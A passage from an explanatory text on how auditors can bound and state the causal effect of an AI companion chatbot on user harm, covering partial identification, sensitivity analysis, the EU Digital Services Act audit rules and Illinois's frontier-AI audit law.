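|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Non-users | 70 | 630 | 700 |

If everybody had used the chatbot, the 60 users would still have come to harm. Nobody knows what would have happened to the 700 non-users, so the total could be anything from 60 to 760 people, or 6% to 76%. If nobody had used it, the 70 non-users would still have come to harm, along with anywhere from none to all of the 300 users, which gives 7% to 37%. The effect of use is the difference between the two shares:

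lowest: 0.06 − 0.37 = −0.31

highest: 0.76 − 0.07 = 0.69

The chatbot could therefore prevent harm to as many as 31% of people or cause harm to as many as 69%. *Identification of Treatment Effects under Conditional Partial Independence* (2017) traces such limits to papers the economist Charles Manski published in 1989 and 1990.

The width of this range is 1, as it would be for any yes-or-no outcome. The log records each person's outcome either with the chatbot or without it, but not both. Outcomes with the chatbot are missing for 70% of people, and outcomes without it are missing for the other 30%. The width is the sum of these two missing shares, which is always 1.

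Before seeing any data, the auditor knew only that the effect was between −1 and 1. The log halves the width of that range, from 2 to 1. The narrower range always includes zero, because every log is compatible with a world in which each person's outcome would have been the same either way. In a simulated example from the tutorial *Partial Identification*, the true effect is 0.27 and the range runs from −0.30 to 0.70. A larger log does not narrow the range further. In an interactive lab that accompanies the tutorial, the width stays at 1.0 as the sample grows from 100 records to 5,000.

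People often call these limits "no-assumption bounds", but they do assume that there is no interference. The 20% rate of harm among users is what happens when 30% of people use the chatbot, and it might change if everybody did. Lafférs and Mellace (2020), in *Identification of the average treatment effect when SUTVA is violated*, calculate how the limits change with the share of people for whom assumptions of this kind may fail. (SUTVA is the usual name for the combined assumption that there is no interference and only one version of the treatment.)

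### An error bound for the range

The upper limit, 0.69, is the share of people who either used the chatbot and came to harm or did neither. The lower limit is that share minus 1, so an auditor can estimate both limits from one proportion. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of 10,000 people gives a proportion within 1.4 percentage points of its true value with 95% confidence, so the auditor can report a range of −32.4 to +70.4 points. With a million people, the margin is 0.14 points.

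This guarantee holds for every sample size and every kind of hidden cause. It is consistent with the theorem of Robins and colleagues, which rules out valid confidence intervals that shrink to the true effect, because this interval shrinks only to the range.

*Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) shows how to make such intervals slightly narrower. When the range is wide, the true effect cannot be close to both ends, so the auditor needs to guard against error at only one of them. In large samples, a margin of 1.64 standard errors at each end then gives 95% confidence, instead of the usual 1.96.

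At any sample size, the simplest version of this method can produce intervals that contain the true value only about 90% of the time instead of 95%. This happens when the range is very narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends. Imbens and Manski correct this by increasing the margin from 1.64 towards 1.96 standard errors as the range narrows, and they prove that the corrected interval is uniformly valid in large samples. The correction hardly matters for a range of width 1, but it does matter when the auditor's assumptions make the range narrow.

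### Assumptions that narrow the range

| Assumption | Effect on harm (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None about confounding | −31 to +69 |
| Use never prevents harm | 0 to +69 |
| Users are at least as prone to harm as non-users | −31 to +10 |
| Both of the above | 0 to +10 |
| Random invitations affect harm only through use | −9 to +51 |

Economists call the assumption that use never prevents harm *monotone response*. The teaching notes *Manski Bounds* explain that it raises the lower limit on the effect to zero. However, an auditor who uses it has assumed the direction of the effect. The assumption would be false if even one person would have harmed themselves had the chatbot not talked them out of it.

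*Monotone selection* is easier to defend. It is the assumption that the people who chose to use the chatbot would come to harm at least as often as the others if everybody used it, and also if nobody did. Then at most 20% of non-users would have come to harm if they had used it, and at least 10% of users would have if they hadn't, so the effect can be no larger than the raw gap of ten points. The assumption is plausible if distressed people seek out companion chatbots, and it gives the auditor a ceiling on the harm the chatbot causes without assuming that it causes any. It would be false if the most vulnerable people were too unwell or too isolated to start using the chatbot.

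An instrument is something that changes how many people use the system but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose the company invites a random half of registered people to try the chatbot, and 50% of those invited use it, compared with 10% of those not invited. In both groups, the rate of harm among users is the same as before, and so is the rate among non-users.

The invited half gives the narrower range for what would happen if everybody used the chatbot, 10% to 60%, because only 50% of those outcomes are missing. The other half gives the narrower range for what would happen if nobody did, 9% to 19%, because only 10% of those outcomes are missing. Since the invitations were random, both ranges apply to the whole population, and the effect is between −9 and +51 points.

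This would be wrong if the invitation itself affected people, for example by making a lonely person feel noticed. The data can sometimes show this, because the two halves may give ranges that do not overlap. The auditor also has to allow for sampling error in every limit, since picking the tightest of several noisy limits tends to make the range too narrow.

### A cap on hidden confounding

An auditor can assume that hidden confounding is limited rather than absent. In the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's version of this assumption, if two people have identical records, one person's odds of using the chatbot are at most Γ times the other's. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) Setting Γ = 1 assumes that nothing hidden influences use, and larger values allow more hidden influence.

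In the example, the odds of harm are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 among users and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 among non-users. The cap limits the missing outcomes as follows:

- If non-users had used the chatbot, their odds of harm would have been between 0.25/Γ and 0.25 × Γ.
- If users had not used it, their odds of harm would have been between 0.11/Γ and 0.11 × Γ.

Turning these odds back into probabilities and combining them with the recorded outcomes gives a range for each cap:

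| Cap (Γ) | Effect on harm (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +10 |
| 1.5 | +5 to +16 |
| 2 | +1 to +21 |
| 2.25 | 0 to +23 |
| 3 | −3 to +28 |
| No cap | −31 to +69 |

The range reaches zero at Γ = 2.25, which is the ratio of the two odds of harm, 0.25/0.11. Sampling error aside, an auditor who is confident that hidden traits change the odds of use by less than this factor can conclude that the chatbot causes harm. That may be a lot to assume, since distress raised the odds of use from 0.25 to 4, a factor of 16, in the invented population at the start.

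An auditor can also state the cap in percentage points. *Identification of Treatment Effects under Conditional Partial Independence* defines it as the most that a person's probability of use could change if one knew how they would fare with the chatbot, or without it. Here the range excludes zero if the cap is below about 16 points. The method also gives ranges for quantiles, which helps an auditor who cares more about the worst-off users than about the average.

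Young and Dillon used a method by Chernozhukov and colleagues that sets a limit on how much of the remaining variation in use and in the outcome a hidden confounder can explain. In a linear version of this calculation for the chatbot, a confounder would have to explain about 13% of the variation in both use and harm to account for the whole ten-point gap.

### What a sensitivity analysis establishes

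All these calculations are forms of sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong hidden confounding would have to be to change a conclusion. It doesn't establish how strong the confounding is, because the log has no information about that. A larger log only makes the 13% more precise.

Auditors often judge whether 13% is plausible by comparing it with the strongest confounder they recorded, as Young and Dillon did. This comparison is sensible if the log includes the main reasons people use the system. If the log contains only account age and phone type, even the strongest recorded confounder will be weak, and a hidden one could easily be several times stronger.

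It also matters which conclusion the auditor tests. Young and Dillon found that an estimate can be far from the true effect even if no plausible confounder could reduce it to zero. They recommend also testing whether a confounder could reduce it to other values, such as the cost of the treatment. Suppose a regulator would act if the chatbot raised harm by at least five points. A confounder that explained about 7% of the variation in both use and harm could bring the estimate down to five, so the finding that harm rose by at least five points is much less secure than the finding that it rose at all.

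### Statements an auditor might sign

The examples below describe a log of 10,000 people with the same rates as before, except for the experimental one, which is invented separately.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Users came to harm 10 points more often than non-users, plus or minus 1.6. | Missing records, or different ways of recording harm for users and non-users |
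| Range | Use changes the share of people who come to harm by between −32.4 and +70.4 points. | Errors in the records, or interference |
| Conditional effect | If hidden traits change the odds of use by at most a factor of 1.5, use raises harm by 3 to 18 points. | Errors in the records, or interference |
| Experimental effect | Three months' access to version 4 raised harm by 2 points, plus or minus 1, among adults who registered in March and agreed to take part. | Faulty randomisation, selective dropout, interference, or an unnoticed change of version |
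| No conclusion | The available evidence does not determine whether use raises or lowers harm. | Overlooked evidence that would have settled the question, such as an experiment the company had already run |

The statement only describes an association among the people in the log and others like them, so hidden confounding cannot make it false. But readers may mistake it for a causal claim. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) openly address this risk in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, a September audit of Reddit's AI search feature. They submitted 10,000 questions three times each and studied which Reddit comments appeared in the answers. Within a discussion, a comment ranked one standard deviation higher by score had 2.88 times the odds of being selected.

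Goyal and colleagues write that their study is observational and "should not be interpreted causally", so it does not show that upvoting a comment makes the AI more likely to use it. They say a causal claim would require changing a comment's visibility, position or wording while keeping its relevance and content fixed, which Reddit's interface does not allow. They also checked how sensitive their results were to hidden differences in relevance, and avoided relying on several smaller associations that failed the check. They did not measure whether the answers affect users' trust, understanding or decisions.

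This is a good model for an auditor, except that the limit appears near the end, after a heading that says the system "picks what was already visible". An audit should state the limit in the same sentence as the finding.

The table's conditional statement about the effect is true but useless if its condition doesn't hold, as when hidden traits change the odds of use by a factor of 5. A company could also quote the effect without the condition. The auditor should therefore give reasons for believing the condition, and should not sign the statement if there are none.

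An auditor can respectably report "no conclusion", although Robins and colleagues note that most familiar statistical procedures cannot return that result. The auditor should also list the evidence that would have allowed a conclusion, so that "no conclusion" doesn't become an excuse for not looking.

### Why "no effect found" is the hardest to support

A company would probably most like an auditor to sign the statement "We found no effect on users". This can mean either that the auditor detected no effect, or that the effect is zero or too small to matter. Readers will assume the second, which logs rarely support.

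Suppose 10% of users and 10% of non-users come to harm. Without assumptions about confounding, the effect could be anywhere from −34 to +66 points. Capping hidden confounding at Γ = 2 narrows the range to between −6 and +7 points. In the earlier example, the conclusion that the chatbot causes harm holds for any hidden confounding below Γ = 2.25. A conclusion of no effect has no such margin, because even slight confounding could hide a small effect, and stronger confounding could hide a large one. A safeguard like the counsellors' check-ins could also produce equal rates of harm.

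Collecting too little data also makes it easier for an auditor to report truthfully that no effect was found. In a log of 200 people with the original rates of harm, 20% and 10%, a standard test would miss the difference at least half the time.

A better statement gives a limit, such as "the effect is no larger than one percentage point", along with its assumptions and confidence level. Supporting such a limit from a log requires a large sample and a cap on hidden confounding very close to Γ = 1. An experiment needs no such cap. With the 37,000 people per arm calculated earlier and a measured difference of zero, it would support a limit of one percentage point for the people and period it covered.

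### The European standard of reasonable assurance

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for the yearly audits that the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms and search engines. For ChatGPT, the first audited period starts around the end of 2026, and the auditor must complete the report within a year of that date.

Auditors must reach their conclusions with a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as "a high but not absolute level of assurance" based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. The definition contains no error rate. The European Commission justifies this level in an explanatory text as a way to ensure the greatest rigour and depth. For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

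These conclusions are about whether the company complied with its obligations, so an auditor can often reach one without knowing how the system affects its users. For instance, the auditor has to assess whether the company analysed each risk diligently, including its probability and severity. Suppose a company's risk assessment claims that its chatbot improves wellbeing, and its only evidence is that users are happier than non-users. The auditor can be highly confident that this analysis is inadequate without knowing whether the claim is true.

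An auditor can less easily avoid causal claims when assessing the measures a company has taken to reduce risks. The regulation requires an analysis of whether these measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and a measure is effective only if it causes the risk to fall. One prescribed method is to compare how the company addressed the risk before and after introducing the measure. On its own, this comparison is weak evidence of an effect, as the Alibaba experiment showed.

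The rules on sampling do not solve this problem. Auditors must justify the size of their sample and how they selected it. The regulation's introductory text suggests that they also identify the margin of error and ensure a low risk that examining all the evidence would have led to a different conclusion. A sample from a confounded log can meet these standards and still be biased, because the whole log has the same bias.

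Some causal claims can still meet the standard. A well-run experiment can provide high assurance about the people, period and version it covered. A log with known propensities can do the same for the effect of an output, if overlap is good and the log is large enough. An estimate of the effect of use from an ordinary log cannot meet the standard without strong independent evidence about the confounding. "High but not absolute" assurance leaves room for a 5% chance of sampling error, but an untestable assumption has no error rate that an auditor could report. When auditors cannot reach reasonable assurance, the regulation requires them to explain why in the report, so they may lawfully reach no conclusion.

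Two further requirements resemble good experimental practice. Auditors must describe the methods they designed before starting and any later changes. They must also state a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors or deviations would affect their findings. For a causal question, they could set this threshold at the smallest effect of interest and calculate the necessary sample size before opening the log.

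### Whether auditors can demand experiments or propensities

European auditors have stronger powers than the vetted researchers who request data under the same Act. The company must give them all the data they need, access to its systems and testing environments, and the help they need to run tests. Auditors must run tests when they have reasonable doubts about compliance. The European Commission defines a test as "measurements, experiments or other checks". The introductory text mentions tests in simulated environments and in production systems, which serve real users.

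This gives auditors a good basis for demanding experiments on the system itself, such as sending it randomised inputs and recording its replies. It is much less clear whether auditors can require the company to randomly assign real users to different treatments. The word "experiments" could cover this, but the articles on access and methods do not mention assigning users or obtaining their consent. A company could reasonably object to a test that exposed people to a suspected harm.

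Those articles don't mention propensities either. If the company has stored them, an auditor can demand them as part of the data. If it hasn't, the auditor may still be able to estimate them by rerunning the same version of the model in the testing environment. The introductory text supports this, since one purpose it gives for tests is to gather information that the company has not previously documented.

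The regulation also requires a written agreement that covers how the auditor will request data. That agreement would be a natural place for the company to commit to logging propensities and unsent replies. The auditor may have limited bargaining power, because the company chooses and hires the auditor.

A regulator can sometimes avoid the causal question by requiring something that auditors can check directly, as in the proposal to test sellers' regret.

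### Audits in Illinois from 2028

The US state of Illinois has enacted a law, SB 315, requiring independent audits of the most advanced AI developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

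Each year, an independent auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements for a published safety framework. The audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards, and the lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. The company must not make payment depend on those results.

The law gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but no right to run experiments or to have the company log propensities. The company may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises.

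The law's scope excludes most of the effects an auditor of a companion chatbot would want to study. The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the Illinois General Assembly defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious wrongdoing without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. In the earlier example of a rare harm, a chatbot with 20 million users harmed 4,000 more people each year. Because those harms would happen to one user at a time, an auditor could truthfully certify that the company had complied with the Illinois law without examining them.
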